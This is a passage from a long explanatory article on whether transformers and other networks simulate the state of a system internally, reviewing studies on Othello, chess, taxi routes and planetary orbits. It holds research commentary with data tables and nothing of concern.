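One of their examples, which is closer to physics, is a robot in a corridor that moves one cell left or right and stays put if a wall blocks it. Without walls, its position would be the number of moves right minus the number of moves left, but blocked moves make that count wrong. A network can instead find the last time the robot was at a wall and count from there, which takes only two layers for a corridor of any length. In a trained network, the researchers found attention heads that picked out the most recent contact with each wall.

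### What the shortcuts cost

Training may not find a shortcut even when one has been proved to exist, so Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems, using sequences of 100 inputs. On every system, including shuffles of five objects, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy. The networks were trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so they could not have memorised the answers. Training was unstable, though, and other runs did worse.

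The networks also failed in ways that a step-by-step method would not. One system was a switch that each input either flipped or left alone, and about half the inputs in training flipped it. Accuracy fell when the researchers made flips much rarer or more common, probably because the network counted all the flips and then checked whether the total was odd or even. A network trained almost entirely on totals around 50 has had little training on a total of 80. If it instead updated the switch after each input, it would not need the total. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

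A recurrent network made no errors in either test. Neither did a transformer that wrote out each intermediate state and relied mainly on recent tokens. That transformer meets the strict version of the updating condition, but only by writing out a chain of thought, so this is output-level simulation.

### Looking inside a network that shuffles objects

Liu's team examined the mechanism in only a few of its networks. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied one task much more closely. They mostly used a 160-million-parameter Pythia model pretrained on ordinary text, which they trained further on a million sequences, each containing 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The model had to give the resulting order after every rearrangement. Unlike the Othello network, which was never trained to output the correct board, this model was trained to output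 the correct order, so unsurprisingly a probe could read the order from its activations. The layer in which the order became readable is more informative.

The researchers set out four methods that the model might use. One relies on parity, meaning whether an order takes an odd or an even number of swaps to reach. Eight is even, so parity narrows the six possible orders of the cups to ABC, BCA and CAB.

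| Method | What a probe should find from layer to layer | Found |
|---|---|---|
| One rearrangement at a time | One more correct order with each layer | no |
| Everything at once | All correct orders after a fixed number of layers | no |
| Pairwise combination | About twice as many correct orders with each layer | in some models |
| Parity first, then pairwise combination | The same doubling, but with parity readable much earlier | in other models |

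The team checked the probe results with an intervention. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then copied activations from the original run into the altered one, starting at the first token. They measured how many tokens they had to copy to restore the original answer. If a model combined our eight swaps in pairs, the information about swap 1 that matters for the final answer would be at the token for swap 2 after one round, swap 4 after two rounds and swap 8 after three. The number of tokens to copy would therefore double with each layer, whereas with step-by-step updating it would grow by one. In the models, the number doubled. In those that used parity, copying also had to restore the right parity, which the models had computed in their early layers.

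Attention patterns were consistent with this. In one model that used parity, an attention head attended more to the odd rearrangements at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with about 3% for the highest-scoring head in a model that relied only on pairwise combination. In models of the second kind, attention branched like a tree, with later layers connecting tokens that were further and further apart.

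Changing only the order of the training examples sometimes changed which method a model learned. Pythia models already trained on text tended to learn pairwise combination, while those starting from random weights tended to use parity first. GPT-2 models were split about evenly. Models that relied only on pairwise combination generally handled longer sequences. After training on sequences of 25 rearrangements, they also worked on sequences of 50, but models that used parity first did not. Both kinds were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, then failed abruptly.

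The 160-million-parameter Pythia model has 12 layers, so it could not have processed 100 rearrangements by handling one per layer. It could have processed the first 12 that way, but the probes showed no evidence that it did.

Pairwise combination meets the looser version of the updating condition, which allows jumps as long as they preserve the dynamics. An effect such as "rotate left" applies to any order of the cups, and combining the effect of swaps 5 and 6 with that of swaps 7 and 8 gives the same result as making all four swaps. The method fails the strict version because the network computes the order after swap 8 in the same layer as the order after swap 7, not from it. The models that used parity first are a less certain case, because their parity count is exact but the rest of the computation varied from run to run and seemed brittle.

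Li and colleagues warn that their tests can rule out methods but cannot prove that a model uses one particular method and nothing else. They also leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language. The disappearing pill in Tang and colleagues' box study gives some reason to doubt that they do, because no combination of correct moves would make the pill disappear. CodeLlama-13B meets neither version for boxes.

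Tracking over long sequences remains difficult for newer models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems into four levels. At the first and easiest level, a program gives each variable a value once and never changes it. The second level allows changes, and the third lets a new value depend on old ones, as when two variables swap values. Shuffling three cups is a third-level problem, and shuffling five is a fourth-level one. None of the pretrained models tested solved even the third level robustly, although they included closed frontier models and open models that mix transformer layers with recurrent ones.

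### Local rules in the Othello network

The general proof about shortcuts helps little with Othello, because the network it describes must be wider the more possible states there are. Three cups have six orders, while an Othello board has about 3 × 10³⁰ arrangements, though games can reach only some of them. The Othello network has 512 activations per layer at each move, so any exact shortcut it uses must depend on some special property of the game.

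In mid-2024, students in a training programme run by Neel Nanda concluded instead that the network computes the board with "many independent decision rules that are localized to small parts of the board", as Melanie Mitchell recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*.

To find the rules, the students started from the directions in the activations that linear probes use to read "mine" and "yours". The small network in each layer is made of units called neurons, and each active neuron adds its own pattern of numbers to the activations. The students compared this pattern with the probe directions to see which squares the neuron affects and how, then worked out when the neuron is active.

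One neuron near the start of the network shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Under the real rules, a player who moves to A4 captures B4 and C4 if both belong to the other player and D4 is already the mover's own. B4, C4 and D4 then all belong to the opponent of whoever moves next. The neuron checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not who owns the discs. This check relies on a neuron in the layer below, which switches the first one off if B4 has not yet appeared in the list of moves.

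The rule is sometimes wrong. If A4 captured discs in a different direction, B4 may still belong to the player about to move, but the neuron shifts it towards "yours" anyway. In these cases the network took longer to identify the owner, and later layers usually corrected the mistake. The students saw the probe's reading for many squares rise and fall through the first five layers before settling, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were adding up and cancelling out. But they had trained the probe on a later layer, so it may just have read the early layers badly.

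The rules for finding legal moves were much more exact. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, each a line of the opponent's discs with the player's own disc at the end. The students found 610 neurons that each detected a group of these patterns almost perfectly across 60,000 positions. Most of these neurons promoted the move that their patterns made legal, but those in the last layer suppressed it. Other neurons responded to how far the game had gone, regardless of which moves had been played. This can also help predict legal moves, because corner squares are almost never legal early on.

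The students presented their findings as an interim report and called the bag of heuristics their best guess. They had traced only a few rules in detail and could not rule out a compact algorithm running alongside them. Mitchell adds that, as far as she knew, the report had not been peer reviewed.

### When do many rules make a model?

Mitchell compares the network to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions quite well, and contrasts these with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She thinks a good world model should be abstract and easy to use, and the network's rules are neither. For example, they could not adapt to a 10-by-10 board. She suspects that people form more abstract models because their memory and speed are limited, while a large network has room for a huge number of special cases.

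The 10-by-10 board is a weak test because the network has no tokens for the extra squares. A program written for 64 squares would also fail on it, even if its rules were elegant. Mitchell's broader point about special cases is stronger, because the rule about A4 does not carry over to other parts of the board, so the network needs separate mechanisms for each part.

A commenter on the students' report replied that any algorithm can look like a collection of local rules from the inside. A short program for checking legal moves loops through the squares and applies the same test to each. Someone who watched the processor without seeing the program would observe a long series of local checks. If the checks all ran at once, as they do in a transformer layer, the observer wouldn't see them in any order either. On this view, a collection of local rules can implement a compact algorithm if a short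 recipe would generate all of them.

The reply is quite persuasive for legal moves. Neurons in three of the layers detect about three-quarters of the 1,036 patterns almost perfectly, and those patterns are the real rule written out square by square. The reply is less persuasive for the board itself, because the one rule described in detail leaves out part of the condition for a capture, and no method of writing out the correct rules would produce a rule with that omission.

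There is also a good reason for the board rules to be rough. Another commenter observed that a component that turned discs over exactly would need information about who owned them before the move, which depends on earlier captures. But the same layer finishes computing both the earlier boards and the current one, so the network must compute each board from unfinished information about earlier ones. One way to do this is to use rules that are probably right.

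Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single model can contain both shallow heuristics and more principled mechanisms, so the useful question is which one the model uses for a given task. They also point to networks that first memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, switch fairly suddenly to a compact method that works on new examples. It is unknown whether the Othello network would make this switch if it were trained for longer.

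As things stand, the network's board computation meets neither version of the updating condition. It has only eight layers, so it cannot process 60 moves one at a time. The looser version requires it to get from any starting position to the right later one. The editing experiments give reason to doubt that it can, because a later layer sometimes restored an edited disc to its original colour. This suggests that the network works at least partly from the list of moves, rather than only updating the board it represents. A direct test would change a disc after move 10 and check whether the board the probe reads after move 12 follows from the edited position.

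### Looking ahead in chess

The best evidence that a network can do more than apply heuristics comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela is not a language model. It receives the board position directly, so it doesn't have to track moves, and it was trained on the choices of a search program. But the version researchers studied is a transformer about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 15 layers and one set of activations for each square. Leela normally runs with a search program that tries out moves, but the studies examined a single forward pass of the network without that program.

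Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve and a weaker network could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The first move makes sense only because of the third. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it moves the knight to g6.

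The team made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into the original one. In layer 10, doing this for the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. Doing it for the most sensitive of the 61 other squares (excluding the first move's destination and the changed square) lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to about 37%.

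One attention head often carried information from the destination of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such connections in the network, had an effect large enough to lower the probability of the right move from 50% to 18%. A simple probe could identify the third move in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

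The experiment most relevant to the updating condition involved attention heads that connect squares the way a particular piece moves. Leela has 29 such heads for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, the team blocked the information that these heads carried away from the rook's destination, which hid what the rook would attack from there. In 60% of the puzzles tested, blocking the heads that matched the moving piece lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5, while blocking those for other pieces made little difference. Leela was evidently using what a piece would attack from a square it had not yet reached.

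Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to later moves. The destination of the fifth move also influenced Leela's choice in most kinds of puzzle, and there were faint signs that the seventh did too. The main attention head seemed to respond to the same arrangement of squares whether it came up in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, as one would expect if the network reused a rule. In puzzles with two good first moves, disrupting the continuation of one often made Leela more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it evaluates more than one line of play.

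Even so, Leela might be recognising familiar combinations. A strong player who has seen many knight sacrifices on g6 may think of h4 at once, without working through the moves in between. This explanation fits the findings that results varied greatly with the type of puzzle and that some mechanisms mattered mainly for checkmates. Jenner's team did not work out the algorithm, and Cruz says his methods cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

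The opponent's replies, the second and fourth moves, are a further problem for a step-by-step account. Playing the game forward means going through the second move to reach the third. Probes could find some information about the replies, but copying activations for their destination squares had no significant direct effect. The experiments also didn't test whether Leela represents the whole board after each move. So there is no evidence that it meets the strict version of the updating condition. It comes closer to the looser version because it uses the consequences of future moves, but to show that it meets that version, researchers would have to read a future position out of the network and check it against the rules of chess.

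Looking ahead doesn't guarantee a good move either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed each layer's activations straight to the part of Leela that chooses a move, to see what it would have played if it had stopped at that layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. All the signs of look-ahead that Jenner's team had found were present in these puzzles, though some of the effects were smaller.

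In most of the puzzles Leela got wrong, the correct move was a sacrifice and Leela played something quieter. But the part of Leela that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favoured safe play, so they adjusted the activations to counteract this. Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong, so its mistakes had not come from a failure to look ahead. Likewise, a language model's wrong answer about a moving object does not by itself show that the model lacks an internal simulation.

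## Unfamiliar routes and rare positions as a test of coherence

One wrong move is weak evidence of what a network represents, but many may form a pattern. If a network predicts from the state of a system, its predictions should be the same however the system reached that state, even by a route that never occurred in training. In 2024, Vafa and his colleagues turned this principle into a test and applied it to taxi routes, Othello and logic puzzles.

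### Two routes to one position

Suppose one Othello game begins C5, C6, D6, as in the earlier example, and another begins D6, C6, C5. Both reach the same position, with black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5, white discs on C6 and E4, and White to move. White can play only C4 or E6, and the same sequences of moves are legal after both openings. A network that gives E6 a probability of 45% after the first opening and 0.2% after the second is not predicting from the position alone.

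Two different positions must differ in which sequences of moves are legal, though not necessarily in which next moves are legal. Whether Black opens with C5 or D6, White can reply C4, C6 or E6, so a test of the next move alone cannot tell the two positions apart. A test of the next two moves can, because C6 followed by D6 is legal after C5 but not after D6, where that square already holds a disc. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the theory of formal languages, guarantees that such a sequence exists for any two genuinely distinct states of a system with finitely many states.

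Vafa and his colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to show how misleading a next-move test can be. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, chooses a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

### Compression and distinction

The team counted a continuation as accepted by a network if the network gave every token in it a probability above 1%.

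The compression score measures whether a network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. For each pair, the team generated 30 continuations that the network accepted after the first history, then checked whether it also accepted them after the second. A pair failed if the network rejected even one continuation, and the score is the average pass rate.

The distinction scores use pairs of histories that lead to different states. Some continuations, like C6, D6 in the example, are legal in the first state but not in the second. Recall is the share of the shortest such continuations that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Among the shortest continuations that the network accepts only after the first history, precision is the share that are legal only in the first state.

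A network has to do well on both compression and distinction. A program that picks columns at random gets a perfect compression score, because it treats all histories alike, but its recall on distinction is zero.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

For the main experiment, the team used records of where Manhattan taxi rides began and ended in early 2014. The records don't include the routes, so the team computed them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW".

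One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the team added random delays to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks, which ignored the real trips. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places that were not in its training data.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
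|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with delays | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks could tell different states apart, but it failed half of the compression tests. It passed all of them when the continuations were only one turn long.

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa says random play has a similar advantage in Othello because it includes bad moves that champions would never make. The random walks also provided 39 times as many tokens as the shortest routes, but quantity alone can't explain the difference, because the routes with delays provided 14 times as many and did not improve compression.

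To visualise what the networks had learned, the team drew a street map from 6,400 routes generated by each one. The drawing program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route took an illegal turn. Even so, the map for the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. The team also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random. But the comparison does not rule out that the network has the right map and sometimes tracks its position on it incorrectly.

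The team also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. This table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Turns replaced | Shortest | Shortest with delays | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

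The shortest routes average about 38 turns, so replacing 1% of turns would have put a detour in only about a third of rides. About a third of rides failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 93% of the time when half of its turns were replaced, so MIT overstates the problem when it reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail.

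### Othello and seating puzzles

The team ran the same tests on the original Othello networks. The one trained on championship games had a compression score of 0.00, a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.27. The one trained on random games scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00.

The compression score may penalize the championship network unfairly. The order of moves can reveal, for example, how strong the players are or which openings they like, so a good predictor of human moves might reasonably predict different continuations from the same position. The detour test avoids this problem because it counts only illegal moves. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the championship network's choices, only 5% of its games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the other network.

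Nanda's students found many rough local rules in a network trained on random Othello games. If such a network can score 0.98 on compression, passing the same-state test shows only that a network's predictions hardly depend on the route, not that the network applies a general transition rule.

The puzzles involved three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". When two different lists of clues leave the same arrangements possible, a model should accept the same further clues after either list. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating, but it passed this compression test in only 21% of cases. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, passed in 53%.

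Each case included up to five further clues, and one inconsistent answer was enough to fail the case. If GPT-4's inconsistencies were independent, it answered about 27% of the clues inconsistently, which is too many to be occasional slips. The models wrote out a chain of thought before answering, so the result reflects their reasoning in text as well as the computation within a forward pass. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

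### Steering a chess network into an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, built chess opponents that try to cause a particular mistake, whereas detours only take a network off its usual routes. They trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods. In new games, the networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

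A program then played White against each network, starting with 1,000 openings from the network's training games. At every turn, it chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeded if the network made an illegal move at any point.

The network trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-token training failed under this attack 97% of the time. Only 45% of all games ended with an illegal move; in 50%, the network signalled the end of a game that wasn't over. The network trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, the collection Karvonen used, looked much sturdier, failing in about 39% of games.

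The network was much less robust when the games started from random legal openings. The attack succeeded in 67% of games after 20 random moves and in 86% after 60. Even an opponent that moved at random caused a failure in 50% of games after 60 random moves, compared with 11% after familiar openings. The network's ability to follow the rules evidently depended a good deal on being in the kinds of positions that people reach.

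Many of the networks also became very unreliable after move 150, the maximum length of a training game. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks have no board representation independent of game length. A simpler explanation is that a GPT-2-style network learns a separate code for each place in its input, and training never adjusts the codes for places beyond the end of the longest game. Even a perfect method for updating the board would receive garbled input from that point on.

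They also tested whether the network bases its moves on the board that a linear probe decodes. If it does, an opponent whose moves make the probe decode the wrong board should cause illegal moves. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, this opponent caused an illegal move in 54% of games, while an opponent that moved at random caused one in 67%. Only 14% of the network's illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board, so the mistakes rarely came from errors in that board.

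Training the network and probe together gave almost perfect board readings but left the strongest attack just as successful. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which small change to the activations would most improve the board reading and which would most improve the predicted move, and found that the two changes were almost unrelated. They conclude that in most of their networks the extracted board plays no causal role in the prediction.

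That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The probes read only the last layer, where the network has almost finished computing its move, whereas the Othello edits also changed earlier layers. A chess network might use its representation of the board in the middle layers and leave an unused copy in the last. To find out, researchers would have to edit the representation in the middle layers and see whether the moves change to match. The results do show that a network can make illegal moves even when a probe can read the board from it perfectly.

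### The map inside the taxi network

The strongest reply to the taxi results is *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the same random-walk network and found a direction in its activations for each intersection. They could use these directions to identify the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

The team then edited the network's activations to change its representation of the taxi's location. Each test used two intersections that were both one turn from the destination but needed different turns to reach it. The team replaced the activation direction for the taxi's actual intersection with the one for the other intersection. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the correct turn for the new intersection, compared with 8% when the team used random intersections instead.

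Another experiment comes close to directly testing the updating condition, r(F(a)) = T(r(a)), with the street map as T. The team inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. For 76.6% of 8,934 streets, it was the one the street leads to, out of more than 4,500 candidates.

The network also uses its earlier positions to work out its current one. On rides of about 30 turns, removing the positions stored at earlier turns cut the accuracy of reading the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%, while removing information about the turns themselves only cut it to 99.0%. Rides can last 99 turns, but position is easiest to read at layer 18, so the network can't be updating its position only by processing one turn per layer.

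The reconstructed map looked so bad because the network represents thousands of intersections in about 244 dimensions, which makes their directions overlap. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, a wrong one can take over. The risk is greatest when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in training and 5.4% of those in the team's version of the map test, but they accounted for 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal turn.

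The same problem affects the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the network had the right position at the end of both histories. It lost the correct position later, during the continuation. When they moved the destination further away but kept the histories the same, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

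They also strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn. This raised the share of rides without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of its location therefore explains a good part of the network's errors, but not all, since more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

This defence does not apply to the networks trained on shortest routes. They represented only 12.7% (without delays) and 17.1% (with delays) of intersections well enough to pass the same 90% test, and probes for street connections also did poorly. They did have an internal compass pointing towards the destination, which may help them find routes without an accurate map. Vafa's conclusion that the networks were very far from recovering the street map fits these two, but it underestimates how much of the map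 the random-walk network recovered.

Small size doesn't explain the failures either. A narrower random-walk network, with a quarter as many activations per layer, completed 77.5% of detour rides, compared with 63.1% for the original. The choice of routes made a much larger difference than size did.

The training objective may also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks trained on the taxi data form better and more compact world models when they also learn to predict their own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks and found that a probe could recover 95% of street connections with this extra objective and 82% without it, but compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.56.

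### Noisy simulation or no simulation

A low compression score can exaggerate small errors. A pair fails if the network rejects any one of 30 continuations, so if rejections were independent, a network that rejected only 2.3% of continuations could fail half of its pairs. The score also depends on the threshold. When Vafa's team lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk network's compression rose from 0.46 to 0.79, while its precision stayed at 1.00 and its recall was still 0.97.

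Independent errors cannot explain the results for the shortest-route network, though. It passed 14% of pairs when the team tried 10 continuations on each. With 30 continuations, it still passed 10%, whereas independent errors would have cut the pass rate to 0.14³, or about 0.3%. Its failures must have been concentrated in certain pairs, which would happen if it handled some situations consistently and others badly.

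People's mental maps are not perfectly consistent either. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell suggests that people probably use a mix of abstract models and heuristics. Someone might sketch a city with two parallel streets meeting and still find a way round a closed road. So an inconsistent map does not prove that there is no world model. But a driver can see the next junction, while the taxi network has to work out its position from the starting point and the turns so far. A blindfolded passenger would be a fairer comparison, and would probably be lost long before the sixtieth turn. This makes some of the random-walk network's mistakes understandable, but not a failure after a single detour.

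The pattern of errors can help to separate a noisy simulation from no simulation at all.

| | Noisy simulation | No simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Different histories of the same state | Similar predictions, apart from noise | Predictions depend on the history |
| After a mistake | Later moves fit one wrong state | Later moves fit no single state |
| Main source of errors | Long sequences of updates | Unfamiliar sequences |
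| Correcting the represented state | Repairs later moves | Makes little difference |

For example, if a noisy simulation puts the taxi one block too far north, its next few turns should be legal from that wrong corner. Without a simulation, there may be no single corner from which all those turns are legal.

The random-walk taxi network mostly fits the middle column. Different histories led to the same represented position, and strengthening the right position repaired many rides. In about a quarter of its illegal turns, a wrong intersection with a partly similar direction had taken over, and removing it cut the probability of an illegal turn by 55%. But the network's position signal also weakened on surprising routes, so unfamiliarity played a part. The chess network trained on human games looks closer to the last column, because its failures rose sharply after random openings. But those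 positions may be harder to track, and finding out whether a noisy simulation causes the errors would require correcting the network's represented board mid-game.

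## Models trained on or prompted with physical trajectories

Strengthening the taxi network's signal for its true position repaired many routes, but a street map involves no masses, speeds or forces. To run similar tests with physical variables, researchers use the motion of planets and springs, which a short program can compute exactly. Some train small transformers only on recorded motion. Others give an ordinary language model a list of measurements in its prompt and have it predict the next one.

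### Two ways to predict an orbit

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Anyone with enough past positions can fit the ellipse and continue it. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

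Both methods predict where the Earth will be next month, but their predictions differ if a mass changes. Suppose a planet starts at the Earth's distance from its star and moves sideways at the Earth's speed, but the star is twice as heavy as the Sun. The planet's acceleration, Gm₂/r², starts at twice the Earth's, so the planet swings in to a third of its starting distance and returns after 141 days. The ellipse fitted to the Earth's orbit still gives a year of 365 days at a nearly constant distance. Someone who watched the new planet for long enough could fit a new ellipse, but could not have derived it from the old one. An ellipse also doesn't show how hard the star pulls on the planet.

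A network that fitted ellipses could still simulate familiar orbits in the looser sense. If it represented the ellipse and the planet's place on it, it could calculate the planet's position at any later time directly. But it would not meet the condition that the rule must also work in unfamiliar cases.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, gave each bin a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

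On new solar systems, the network's mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,100 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,100 times smaller.

If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should be enough to teach it to output forces. The team trained it further on the orbits in our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. It predicted both the direction and the strength of the force poorly at the other points. By comparison, a very simple method did well. It received the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar points with known forces.

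The team then trained the network on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and looked for a formula that described its predictions. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of operations such as addition, multiplication and cosines for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. On five samples of predictions, it found five different formulas. One was

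F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

which doesn't even contain the distance. From the predictions of the simple method, the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

The five formulas are good evidence that the network does not apply Newton's law, but they do not establish Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that it behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same network and differed only in which 1,000 test points the team had drawn at random. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if no short formula fits well, small differences between samples can change which one it returns.

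The comparison was also unfair because the simple method received the planets' masses, while the network received only positions, plus two correct forces for each test system during its extra training. The network could infer almost nothing about a planet's mass from its positions, because a planet twice as heavy feels twice the force and follows almost the same path around a much heavier star. The planets' masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000, and the forces varied with them. This problem doesn't affect the test on our own solar system, where the team scaled the forces so that each planet's largest was 1.

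A further check largely answers the objection. The team trained another network on pairs of bodies that had more similar masses and circled their common centre of mass. The lighter body traces the larger orbit, so the positions reveal the ratio of the masses. The recovered formula was

F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

This force correctly grows with one of the masses and weakens with distance, but it doesn't depend on the other mass and it weakens at the wrong rate.

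### The inductive bias probe

Because force is only one quantity, the team also wanted a general test of what a network relies on when it learns something new. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so every learner has to favour some over others, a preference called its inductive bias. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should favour rules that depend on the state, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

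The test, called an inductive bias probe, has six steps.

1. The researchers choose the state they want to test for.
2. They invent 100 small tasks in which the right answer depends only on that state. For orbits, each answer was a weighted sum of the state variables, and each task had 100 examples.
3. They train a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. All 100 copies then give answers for the same new inputs.
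5. The researchers compare the answers for pairs of inputs. Two inputs with nearly the same state should get nearly the same answer from each copy. Two inputs with very different states should often get different answers.
6. They repeat the procedure with a simple model that receives the true state, which shows how closely the answers ought to agree.

This probe does not read activations, unlike those in earlier sections. The orbit network did badly on it. Copies of the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

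The team also applied the probe to Othello, where the state is the board and each invented task gave every board a random label of 0 or 1. They calculated one score for giving the same answer when two lists of moves lead to the same board, and another for giving different answers when the boards differ. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. They also trained the networks on three questions about the board that were more natural than the random labels. The table compares a transformer trained on 20 million games with one that started from random weights.

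| | Random weights | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same answer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different boards, different answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The trained network's top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it did no better than the untrained network on the first score and worse on the second. It did much better on the three questions, so training must have taught it something about the board that it could use for new tasks. Across all the models, those with better probe scores tended to do better on the questions (correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97), but the transformer's probe scores alone would not have shown its improvement.

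The random labels may explain the discrepancy. Nanda and colleagues found that an Othello network represents each square along its own direction, which makes it easy to count discs. A random label is assigned to the whole board and can't be computed as a simple sum over squares. A network could therefore represent the board accurately and still have trouble learning such labels from 100 examples.

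The mistakes followed a pattern in all five kinds of model. The copies were more likely to give two different boards the same answer if the boards allowed the same next moves, as they do after the openings C5 and D6. When the team trained networks of another design, Mamba, to output the whole board, they often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Next-token training rewards a network for getting the legal moves right, so it makes sense that this information is the easiest to reuse.

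The team also ran the probe on a simpler problem, in which a walker moves along a line of five cells. The transformer scored lower than all four other designs, which pass information from each input to the next. This is consistent with the idea that step-by-step updating makes the state easier to reuse, although the designs differ in other ways.

The probe is a limited test of internal simulation because it measures what the network does after more training. A network could use an exact state to predict orbits without relying on that state when it learns an unrelated task. A low score is therefore evidence mainly against the fourth condition, that the rule carries over to unfamiliar cases.

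### Which designs lead to forces?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure to three design choices.

The first was dividing space into bins. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other, but their tokens are unrelated before training, so the network has to learn that they are neighbours. In the network that Vafa's team released, a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its token's learned vector with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. In a smaller experiment with sine waves, doubling the number of bins meant the network needed about 2.2 times as much training data to learn an equally good map.

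Liu and colleagues argue that without an accurate map the network cannot compute distances, let alone forces. But the vectors they probed are only the input to the first layer. Later layers can combine these vectors, and the network's predictions were so accurate that those layers must extract positions quite precisely.

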